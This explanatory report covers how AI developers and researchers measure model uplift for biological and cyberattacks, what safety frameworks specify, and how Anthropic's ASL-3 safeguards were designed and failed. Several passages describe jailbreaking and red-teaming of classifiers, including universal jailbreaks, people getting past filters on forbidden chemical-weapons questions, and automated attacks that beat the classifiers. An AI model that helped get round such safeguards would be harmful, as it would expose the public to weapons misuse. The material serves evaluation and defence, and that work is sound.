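# How AI's help to bioterrorists and cyberattackers is assessed, and the safeguards proposed

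## What uplift means and how developers set limits on it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain laboratory methods, find flaws in computer code and carry out long tasks on their own. Much of this ability is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm. A vaccine researcher and a person planning an attack may need the same method, and someone who finds a software flaw can either fix it or exploit it. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers therefore try to measure how much models help people carry out biological attacks and cyberattacks, and the companies restrict their models based partly on the results.

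Risk assessments are meant to measure uplift, which is how much better someone does at a harmful or dual-use task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have, usually the internet.

### A comparison with a baseline

Uplift is the help a model gives beyond a baseline, such as a web search. A correct answer to a dangerous question may therefore give no uplift if a search would turn up the same answer. Developers use different baselines. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study from Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) compare people who have a model with people who have a search engine. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures uplift against the tools available in 2021, before the public had capable chatbots. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures it against a world without generative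 AI.

A model's marginal risk is the risk that releasing it adds to what existing models and other sources already allow. Comparing a new model with those that competitors already sell gives this marginal risk. The model can look harmless in that comparison even if it looks dangerous compared with the tools of 2021.

The arithmetic can mislead too. Suppose that 1% of people succeed at a task with the internet alone and 2% succeed with a model (the figures are invented). The model has doubled the success rate and raised it by one percentage point, and a reader told only about the doubling will be more worried than one told only about the one-point rise. In 1,000 attempts the difference is ten extra successes, which would matter little for a school exam but a great deal if the task were causing an epidemic. A rise from 50% to 51% is also one point, but the ratio is only 1.02, and no ratio can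 be calculated when nobody in the comparison group succeeds. Reporting the success rates both with and without the model is therefore safer than reporting only a ratio or a difference.

### From uplift to risk

Uplift is one ingredient in an estimate of risk. In the simplest version, the expected harm over some period is N × p × H, where N is the number of people who try, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and H is the harm done by a success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between that product with AI and without it:

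N₁p₁H₁ − N₀p₀H₀

If 100 people try in a decade and each success kills 1,000, then raising the chance of success, p, from 1% to 2% raises expected deaths from 1,000 to 2,000. If the model also leads 50 more people to try, expected deaths rise to 3,000. A trial with volunteers can estimate only the change in p. Estimates of how many people will try and how many each success will kill come from history, intelligence and judgement, so two people can accept the same trial and still disagree widely about the risk.

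For cyberattacks, N may change the most. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes capability uplift, which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which lets attackers do more of what they already do, faster. It treats both as reductions in the time, labour and expertise an attack takes, and looks for the steps that have required the most of these. Improving those steps can help an attacker most because, when an attack needs every one of a chain of independent steps to work, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Improving a step that already works 90% of the time can raise the overall chance by a factor of about 1.1 at most, while improving one that works 2% of the time can raise it up to fiftyfold.

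### Who gains, and what they gain

How much a model helps depends on who uses it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), suggests that someone with basic university biology may gain more than a complete novice, because that person can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. Specialists are likelier to gain speed and help with troubleshooting than a new ability. States and well-funded groups may gain least in relative terms, but a modest improvement can matter more for them because they already have the staff and laboratories. In terms of the formula, there are many novices who rarely succeed and a few experts who start from a higher p and could do more harm, so a result for one group can't simply be applied to the other.

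Knowledge also differs from hands-on skill. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and which is hard to convey in writing. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI's help so far shows up mainly in digital tasks. They cite one study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as others at computer-based biology, and a trial with 153 people in which access to models did not significantly improve completion of laboratory tasks. However, they also cite an analysis arguing that the barrier of tacit knowledge is overstated. The distinction matters much less in cyberattacks, because most of the work is digital and a model can do it as well as explain it. Many cyber tests have no human participants.

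### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about uplift ranges from tests that software can mark in minutes to records of real attacks, and realism broadly rises with cost.

Question benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, are among the least expensive assessments. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, Chan and colleagues report that the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists answering within their own specialities. That is strong evidence of knowledge, but it does not show that anyone could complete an experiment with the model's help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, adds that models may have seen the questions in training, and that a benchmark no longer distinguishes between new models once they all score near the top. Benchmarks are most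 useful for ruling out concern about a model, because one that fails the questions probably can't give a user much help.

An agent task gives the model tools and a goal instead of a question. In cybersecurity, the usual form is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a larger test in which the model must work its way through a simulated network. In a similar set of biology tests described by Chan and colleagues, a model wrote scripts that directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly. These tasks show what a model can do, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that testers tell the model exactly what to look for and that cyber ranges may contain no defenders. It adds that scores depend on the "scaffolding", the software through which a model plans and uses tools, which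 differs between developers. Better scaffolding may appear after the test, so OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on a model's abilities.

In expert red teaming, specialists play the attacker. They often use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training or filters, so that they can measure its ability without refusals getting in the way. Experts can follow up on a surprising answer, which a fixed test doesn't allow, and one success proves that a dangerous ability exists. But it doesn't show how often a novice would get the same result, because an expert knows what to ask and notices when the model is wrong.

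Only a trial with people measures uplift directly. The cleanest design is the randomized controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to a group with the model or a group without it. Trials are slow and expensive, and their results depend heavily on what the researchers choose to measure. For example, in the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues asked 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had only a search engine. Another had a pre-release model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had AI help. The researchers had decided in advance that uplift would count as "material" only if, on at least one measure, the gain was statistically significant and equal to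 at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones.

Only the radiological plans met the rule, and the biological plans showed the least uplift. Amazon added training data and updated its content filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Setting the rule beforehand makes wishful reading of the result less likely, but the rule is strict. It requires a gain of a tenth of the scale, which is ten percentage points on a scale of 0 to 100%, so a doubling from 1% to 2% could never count. In the biological domain, the lowest of the experts' average estimates that an AI-assisted plan would deliver a weapon was 7%, so no gain on that measure could have reached ten points, even from zero. A plan could still qualify on other measures, such as technical accuracy. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are expert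 opinion about what would have happened.

Records of real misuse are the most realistic evidence but the least controlled. In March 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues concluded from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and from their own tests, that AI was giving attackers speed and scale more than new abilities. Models have improved enormously since then. Such records include only the misuse that someone detected, and they have no comparison group to show what attackers could have done without AI. They are also available only after the misuse has happened. The absence of records therefore offers little reassurance about a kind of attack that has never happened, and OpenAI accepts that it may need safeguards against harms that have not yet occurred.

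### From a test result to a safeguard

Developers use safety frameworks to make decisions based on such evidence. These published policies specify in advance which abilities require which protections. A framework starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack, by what route, and where AI could help. The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The threshold describes what a model could do in practice, such as "can help a novice make a known weapon". No benchmark measures this directly, so someone has to judge whether the test results show that a model has reached the threshold.

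OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that serves as a warning sign. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results and may order a "deep dive", such as red teaming or a study in a wet lab, where people handle biological materials. The group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to trigger before a model reaches the dangerous level. It also has a lower biological tier for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is looser about procedure. The company says it cannot yet specify which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and promises instead to publish its reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months.

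| | Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Google, version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons | CB-1: significant help to people with basic technical training | High: meaningful help to novices | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm at severe scale |
| Novel biological weapons | CB-2: the model can replace scarce top-level expertise | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work itself | No separate level |
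| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: automates attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: does so against many hardened systems, using zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Consequence | Classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, security for the model's parameters; wider coverage at CB-2 | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Safeguards, a recommended security level and a written safety case before release |

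The table makes the thresholds look firmer than they are. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that its members have no agreed meaning for "significant" uplift in cybersecurity, and the same could be said of "meaningful" in the biological row. What happens when a model reaches a threshold has also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic once promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, arguing that if careful developers stop while others go on, the least careful will set the pace. The argument has force, but the change makes it harder for outsiders to tell in advance what finding would stop a release. OpenAI's framework still requires the company to halt development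 at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. But in August 2026, when its model Astra seemed close to that level in cybersecurity, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

All three companies allow marginal risk to be considered. Google may count a release as adding little danger if other public models are equally capable and poorly protected. OpenAI may lower its requirements after a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the competitor. At Anthropic, a decision that relies heavily on such reasoning needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The argument for considering marginal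 risk is that withholding a model that adds no danger deprives users of its benefits without protecting anyone. But if five companies in turn each release a model slightly more capable than the last, every release may pass the marginal test while the gap from the 2021 baseline grows.

### What the law requires

Some of these assessments are now compulsory. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies can show compliance by following the Act's Code of Practice, which requires them to consider large-scale cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, including whether a model lowers the barriers for attackers. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act as adopted lets the European Commission enforce them from August 2026. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January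 2026 according to the news site TensorFeed, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. The law covers expert-level help with a biological weapon where one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. It exempts information that is publicly available in similar form elsewhere, so public information serves as the baseline. Its cyber provisions are narrower, covering attacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight. Neither law prescribes a test or a passing score. The legal threshold for harm is also far lower than the companies' own. OpenAI reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It therefore keeps a separate document for its legal duties, the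 *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Anthropic does much the same.

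## Early planning studies by RAND and OpenAI

Researchers ran the first experiments with human participants on biological uplift in 2023 and early 2024. The participants used GPT-4 and other chatbots of that generation, so their scores don't apply to current models. Researchers still cite the results, some as a warning and others as reassurance, and those running later trials have faced the same measurement problems.

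### A classroom exercise

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). People without scientific training tried to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Three groups of three or four people, each sharing a computer, questioned GPT-4, Bard and several other chatbots for an hour. The groups reported that the chatbots had named candidate viruses and described ways of obtaining them, mostly without refusing.

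Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists had credibly identified such agents. They conceded that the chatbots of 2023 could not guide a non-expert through the whole process. Their proposals included having outsiders test models before release, screening all orders for synthetic DNA, and removing the most dangerous papers from training data. By their preliminary estimate, those papers made up less than 1% of PubMed, the main database of biomedical research.

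The exercise had no control group working with a search engine alone, so it could not measure uplift. The students could also search the web on their own devices, which makes it hard to say how much the chatbots contributed. Soice and colleagues call it a qualitative classroom exercise and say they did not keep the detailed records a rigorous experiment needs. The exercise did show that the chatbots' safeguards were weak at the time.

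### RAND's attack plans

RAND, an American policy research organisation, added the missing comparison. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 three-person "cells" of researchers play attackers planning a biological attack. Twelve of the cells formed the main comparison. Each of these was supposed to include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with language model experience, though not all members knew much about bioterrorism.

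RAND used four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, and two others also had a chatbot, either "LLM A" or "LLM B" (RAND did not name the models). RAND assigned these tools to the cells at random. Each cell had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work on it for up to 80 hours.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave provisional scores, met for two days to hear the reasons behind the highest and lowest, and then scored again. Mouton and colleagues combined the biological score B and the operational score O into a "viability" score, √(B × O). A plan that is strong on only one side gets a lower score from this geometric mean than from an ordinary average. For example, one cell with LLM A scored 1.25 for biology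 and 4.50 for operations, so its viability score was 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

| Average score of the four cells | Biology | Operations | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4.13 | 3.06 | 3.52 |
| Internet and LLM A | 3.63 | 3.94 | 3.64 |
| Internet and LLM B | 3.13 | 2.81 | 2.96 |

On average, the cells with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower for viability than those without. The difference was not statistically significant, since the p-value was 0.64 and researchers usually require one below 0.05. A p-value of 0.64 means that if the chatbots made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. None of the plans, with or without AI, reached the part of the scale that the experts labelled satisfactory.

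However, twelve teams are too few to detect a small effect. Mouton and colleagues estimated that the smallest difference they could have detected was about one point, and that they would have needed a sample ten times larger to detect one of 0.22. Their published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the results are consistent with a chatbot making plans considerably worse or raising their scores by as much as 0.8 points, nearly a quarter of the internet-only average.

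The three extra cells differed widely in expertise and score. Two consisted of people with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, and they scored only 2.12 and 1.25 despite having a chatbot. The third, whose members were very experienced with language models, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. Mouton and colleagues attributed that score mainly to diligent reading of published research rather than to the model. The score may also be somewhat generous, because only four experts marked the plan and they skipped the formal discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the make-up of a team seemed to matter more than access to a chatbot. If so, a trial with four teams per condition was unlikely to isolate the chatbot's effect.

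### OpenAI's five tasks

OpenAI published its own study in the same month, January 2024, with more people and narrower questions. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use the internet alone and 25 to use the internet plus GPT-4. Everyone worked individually.

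The participants wrote answers to five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific designed the tasks around different agents so that nobody could combine the answers into a usable plan. Sessions lasted up to five hours, and the median participant needed about three.

The experts used a helpful-only research version of GPT-4 under supervision at a secure site, while the students used the standard version. Graders who did not know which answers had AI help scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy and completeness. Accuracy meant including the key steps, and completeness meant including the details needed to carry them out.

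Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI found no clear effect on the originality of the answers, the time they took or how difficult people found the tasks. It called the accuracy result "at most a mild uplift" and said that none of the differences was statistically significant.

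The gains in completeness are the weaker evidence because, as OpenAI pointed out, chatbots tend to write at length, while people who search the web don't always write down everything they find. Experts and students also used different models, so the results don't show that experts benefit more. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts', and students spent some of their time trying to get around refusals.

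Participants who missed an early step received no accuracy points for the later ones. Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who had found nothing. The rule is defensible, since one failed step can ruin a real attempt, but it adds to the variation in individual scores, which makes an average gain harder to detect.

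### Why the gains did not reach significance

Whether a gain is statistically significant depends on its size, how widely individual scores vary and the number of people. With 25 people in each group, a real difference must be at least about 0.7 standard deviations for a standard one-sided test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how far scores spread around their average, and a difference of 0.7 is large by the standards of most research on people.

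OpenAI then set a stricter test for statistical significance. Its study compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures for each of five tasks, separately for experts and students, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, testing each at the 5% level would give about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Applied to all 50, it would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001 and raise the smallest difference the study could reliably detect to more than 1.1 standard deviations.

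OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without the correction. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that this was the test that mattered, because the correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, and this study was meant to find out whether a chatbot makes people more accurate. That seems right as a criticism of the headline. But accuracy was one of five measures, and singling it out after seeing the results introduces hindsight. It would be better to run a follow-up with more experts and a single test chosen in advance, as Marcus recommended.

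Some of Marcus's other arguments are less convincing. He noted that more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it on all five tasks, and compared this with five coin flips all coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so if the better biologists happened to land in the GPT-4 group, all five results would lean the same way. He also pointed to one task on which four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, against one of 25 without. If GPT-4 had no effect, chance would put at least four of those five people in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

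OpenAI doubted that statistical significance was the right standard. Conventional tests mainly guard against false alarms, but in this field a missed danger could do far more harm. Relaxing the test would still not show whether a gain of 0.88 points matters, and OpenAI said it did not know how large a gain would be dangerous. Larger trials would narrow the uncertainty, but OpenAI had reason to limit their size because they cost more and expose more people to dangerous information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, accepts that small studies can be useful but warns evaluators not to overstate their results.

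### How far the results reassure

Refusals are one reason not to conclude from the two studies that chatbots did not help would-be attackers. LLM A declined many detailed questions from RAND's cells, which often went back to a search engine. LLM B answered more freely, but its users lost time checking its answers. RAND therefore measured models and their safeguards together. This is a fair test of what a public chatbot offers to someone who can't get past its safeguards. It is much weaker evidence of what the same model could do without them, and RAND did not test any model without guardrails. OpenAI's experts did have such a model, and their gains were larger. But the two studies differed in too many other ways, including the tasks, the time allowed and the use of teams, for anyone to be sure that refusals explain the difference.

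Both studies also assessed only written work. A better plan may still fail in the laboratory, so the gains in OpenAI's scores may overstate the danger. But a chatbot that adds little to a plan might still help someone whose experiment has gone wrong, which neither study could detect. For this reason, later studies, including *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), measured AI's help with laboratory work.

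Sceptics mainly stress that having a plan is far from being able to carry out an attack. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argued that an attacker usually needs information only in the early steps of a long process. The attacker must still obtain materials, do skilled laboratory work and spread the result. If those steps remain very unlikely to succeed, better information changes the overall risk little. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. One of their two sources is Kevin Esvelt, who conceived the MIT exercise and reached a far more worried conclusion.

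The historical record gives sceptics some support. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, with a median death toll of zero. OpenAI found that dangerous instructions were easier to find online than it had expected, and inferred that a lack of something other than information, such as laboratory access or expertise, was probably holding attackers back. However, few people in those 50 years could consult a patient expert at any hour, so the record can't establish what happens when many people can.

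Peppin and colleagues rely too heavily on the lack of statistically significant results. They take it as evidence that chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk, but RAND's study could have missed a sizeable effect, and OpenAI's result depended on the choice of test. They also acknowledge that nobody had studied how better information affects the later steps of an attack. That gap weakens the alarming forecasts, but it also means that nobody had tested the sceptics' assumption that those steps would remain as hard as before. Peppin and colleagues called the danger a future risk rather than an immediate threat, and said that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

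The models changed quickly after these studies. RAND's results applied to the chatbots of summer 2023, and OpenAI's participants used a GPT-4 that could not browse the web or run data analysis. Peppin and colleagues note that by the end of 2024, OpenAI had reported that its o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, though it could not replace hands-on skill. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High level for biology. The company later placed ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and run code, at that level, according to *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit organisation concerned with nuclear and biological threats.

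RAND has since published a paper that reaches the opposite conclusion from its 2024 report. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) put questions to three models from 2024 and judged that they could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. They argued that flawed safety assessments, including those that treat the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier, have created a false sense of security. Their evidence is their own conversations with the models, so, like the MIT exercise, it lacks a comparison with people using a search engine.

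## The decision to protect Claude Opus 4 without proof of danger

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, under stricter protections than it had given any earlier model. The company had no proof that Opus 4 was dangerous, and said in its announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, that it had not yet determined whether the model needed the protections.

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is meant to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and attempts at theft by sophisticated groups without state backing. Anthropic had released all its previous models under ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests and guarding their weights (the trained parameters) against opportunistic thieves. Anthropic's policy at the time required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical,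 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That threshold was a forerunner of today's CB-1.

The rule also covered any model that Anthropic could not show to be far enough below the threshold, and Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 on this basis. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, an article for Time, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the model was too close to rule the risk out, though Anthropic was not claiming to know that it was risky. Kaplan added that Anthropic could return the model to ASL-2 if further tests showed that it didn't need the protections. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released alongside it, stayed at ASL-2.

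### The acquisition trial

The most direct evidence came from a controlled trial in which one group had only the internet and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had eight to ten people, whom Anthropic hired through the contracting firms SepalAI and Mercor. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

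The internet-only group scored 25% on average. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives 42% (± 11 points) for people with Sonnet 4 and 63% (± 13 points) for people with Opus 4, which Anthropic calculated as 1.70 and 2.53 times the internet-only score. The earlier Sonnet 3.7 had reached 1.53 times. Plans written with the Claude 4 models contained substantially fewer critical failures, the errors serious enough to defeat a plan, but every participant made some, including those with Opus 4.

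Opus 4 fell slightly short of Anthropic's level of concern, which was set at 2.8 times the internet-only score. The margin of 13 points gives a range from 50% to 76%, or roughly 2.0 to 3.0 times the internet-only score, which includes 2.8. Sonnet 4's range ends at about 2.1. The ratio also depends on a very small comparison group. If that group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4 would have reached 2.8. In a group of ten, one person scoring 25 points lower would have lowered the average that much. These results can't establish whether the model was dangerous or safe, but they do support the claim that Anthropic couldn't tell.

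Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presented the trial as an update to RAND's, which had found no significant effect. Models had improved since 2023, but RAND had tested chatbots with their safeguards on, so better models may account for only part of the change in results.

Anthropic accepted that written plans are an imperfect proxy for an attack. Its other evidence supported the trial's result but was inconclusive. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days questioning Opus 4, with and without its safeguards. They found substantially more risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, but also critical errors that would stop many attackers from succeeding. A 2024 pilot in a wet lab had shown no uplift from an earlier Claude model, but it had only eight participants and used basic protocols, and the people with only the internet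 did surprisingly well. Anthropic drew attention to that group's success, which suggested to it that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people think, though a sceptic could cite the lack of uplift.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Anthropic also tested its models' knowledge with the Virology Capabilities Test. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio designed the test's 322 questions, many of which depend on images. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities, and they could use the internet.

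Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if the person picks every correct one and no others. One mistake makes the whole answer wrong, so the score doesn't mean that specialists misjudge four out of five laboratory problems.

The same rule applies to a model, yet it can still beat specialists in their own field, most likely because its training data is so broad. A virologist learns troubleshooting mainly from failures in their own laboratory and those of close colleagues, and even a narrow speciality includes techniques that any one person has rarely used. A model's training data includes papers, books and online discussions from many laboratories, so it may describe a fault the specialist has never seen. Within a year, Claude models went from scoring below the experts to scoring comfortably above them.

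This is evidence that a chatbot can supply some practical know-how, because some of it is evidently written down. But the test gives the model a clear description of the problem. A novice would have to notice that something was wrong, describe it accurately, and then carry out the repair.

The test also did little to help decide which models needed ASL-3. Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic kept at ASL-2, scored 39.7%, and Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model in February 2026, scored 48.3%. Both scores are far above the experts' scores, and Anthropic now reports the result only to follow the trend. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of this kind, but not on the Virology Capabilities Test, which can therefore still rank models. However, nobody has established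 what score would indicate danger.

### Six layers of protection

Anthropic described its safeguards as "defence in depth", meaning that each layer should catch some of what the others miss. It set out most of the safeguards in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) when it released Opus 4, and reviewed them in its *Risk Report* nine months later.

| Layer | May 2025 | February 2026 |
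|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Check requests and answers, and block information needed for a weapon | In use, with repeated changes to make them stronger and cheaper |
| Later review of traffic | Slower, more powerful classifiers look for signs that someone has beaten the first set | Given less priority, because Anthropic found the results hard to act on |
| Vetting of exempt users | Staff check an organisation's legitimacy, security and compliance before lifting the classifiers | At large organisations, exemptions go to individual employees who need them |
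| Rewards for reported weaknesses | $1,500 to $26,000 | Up to $45,000, with over 100 active participants a month |
| Rapid response | Many fixes within 1 to 10 days, but weeks or months for deeper flaws | Fixes took longer than Anthropic had hoped |
| Protection of weights | Security against most thieves, though not states | Same aim; sophisticated insiders also remain outside it |

By February 2026, one life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, and a few hundred other users had their own. Anthropic was also willing to serve models without classifiers to any authorised US government user on secret networks. Millions of people hold the necessary clearances, though far fewer would have both a reason and a place to use the models.

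The classifiers matter most for the general public. Anthropic tested earlier versions in a public challenge to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four did so on all eight, taking an estimated 50 hours on average. The classifiers Anthropic later deployed were smaller and meant to block fewer harmless requests, and the company warned that they might be easier to beat.

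Anthropic interpreted its standard for the safeguards, "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse, as a duty to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, without promising that nobody would get past them. It assumed a non-expert would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months to cause such harm. The main danger would then be a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field without spoiling the answers. Anthropic expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. In February 2026 it said it had not learned of any public ones since the launch, although its paid testers had found some privately.

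One day in ten is reassuring only if an attacker needs continuous help. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that someone might be stuck on just one or two problems, which a single conversation could solve. Anthropic acknowledges that it is less confident in its safeguards in that case. It argues that most attackers would benefit more from long-term help, which is plausible, but the acquisition trial can't support this argument because participants had at most two days.

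The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a more basic failure in its August 2026 risk report, one that had gone unnoticed since the launch. The classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off logging as well as blocking, so later review could not have caught the problem either. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors' checks could not have stopped a would-be attacker.

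Anthropic then used a model to search the transcripts, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few were potentially dual-use. The harm was therefore probably slight, but several layers of safeguards had failed together because one setting controlled them all.

Paid testing may also have missed weaknesses. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported that the company had run an automated red-teaming system against three generations of its biological classifiers, using the same eight questions as the reward programme. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations of question and classifier, and took one or two days rather than weeks or months. Anthropic can use such a system to find and fix flaws sooner, but a capable attacker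 might build one too. Anthropic says it can't guarantee any particular level of protection against future attackers.

### OpenAI's first High rating

OpenAI made a similar choice two months after Anthropic. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High in biology, the first time it had given a model that rating. OpenAI said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the agent had reached that level. Its safeguards included automated monitoring of conversations, action against users' accounts and rewards for people who reported weaknesses.

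Anthropic's policy had already specified what to do in a doubtful case, whereas OpenAI relied more on judgement at the time. The two decisions together don't show that the danger was real, since each company was acting on a risk it couldn't rule out. But they did reduce the business each company stood to lose by being cautious, because a customer whose request one company blocked could less easily take it to the other.

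### Acting before the evidence is in

The argument for precaution is that a company can relax unnecessary safeguards when it knows more, although they will have blocked some researchers' legitimate questions. If it fails to protect a dangerous model, the first clear sign may be an epidemic. Kaplan told Perrigo that most other things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, while Covid had killed millions.

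Anthropic cites an estimate that Covid did about $16 trillion of harm in the United States. Safeguards that cost society $160 million a year (an invented figure) would be worth it if they lowered the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by one in 100,000. No trial with ten people per group could detect a change that small, so waiting for proof would mean adding the safeguards long after they had become worthwhile.

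The same arithmetic can justify almost any restriction, including one that slows vaccine research, unless someone can estimate how much the restriction lowers the risk. Anthropic said in 2025 that nobody could quantify this risk with solid real-world statistics. It has also limited how far it applies the precautionary argument. As of February 2026, it had not extended its classifiers to all the biology that might contribute to novel weapons, because doing so could hold back beneficial research and it was unsure that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

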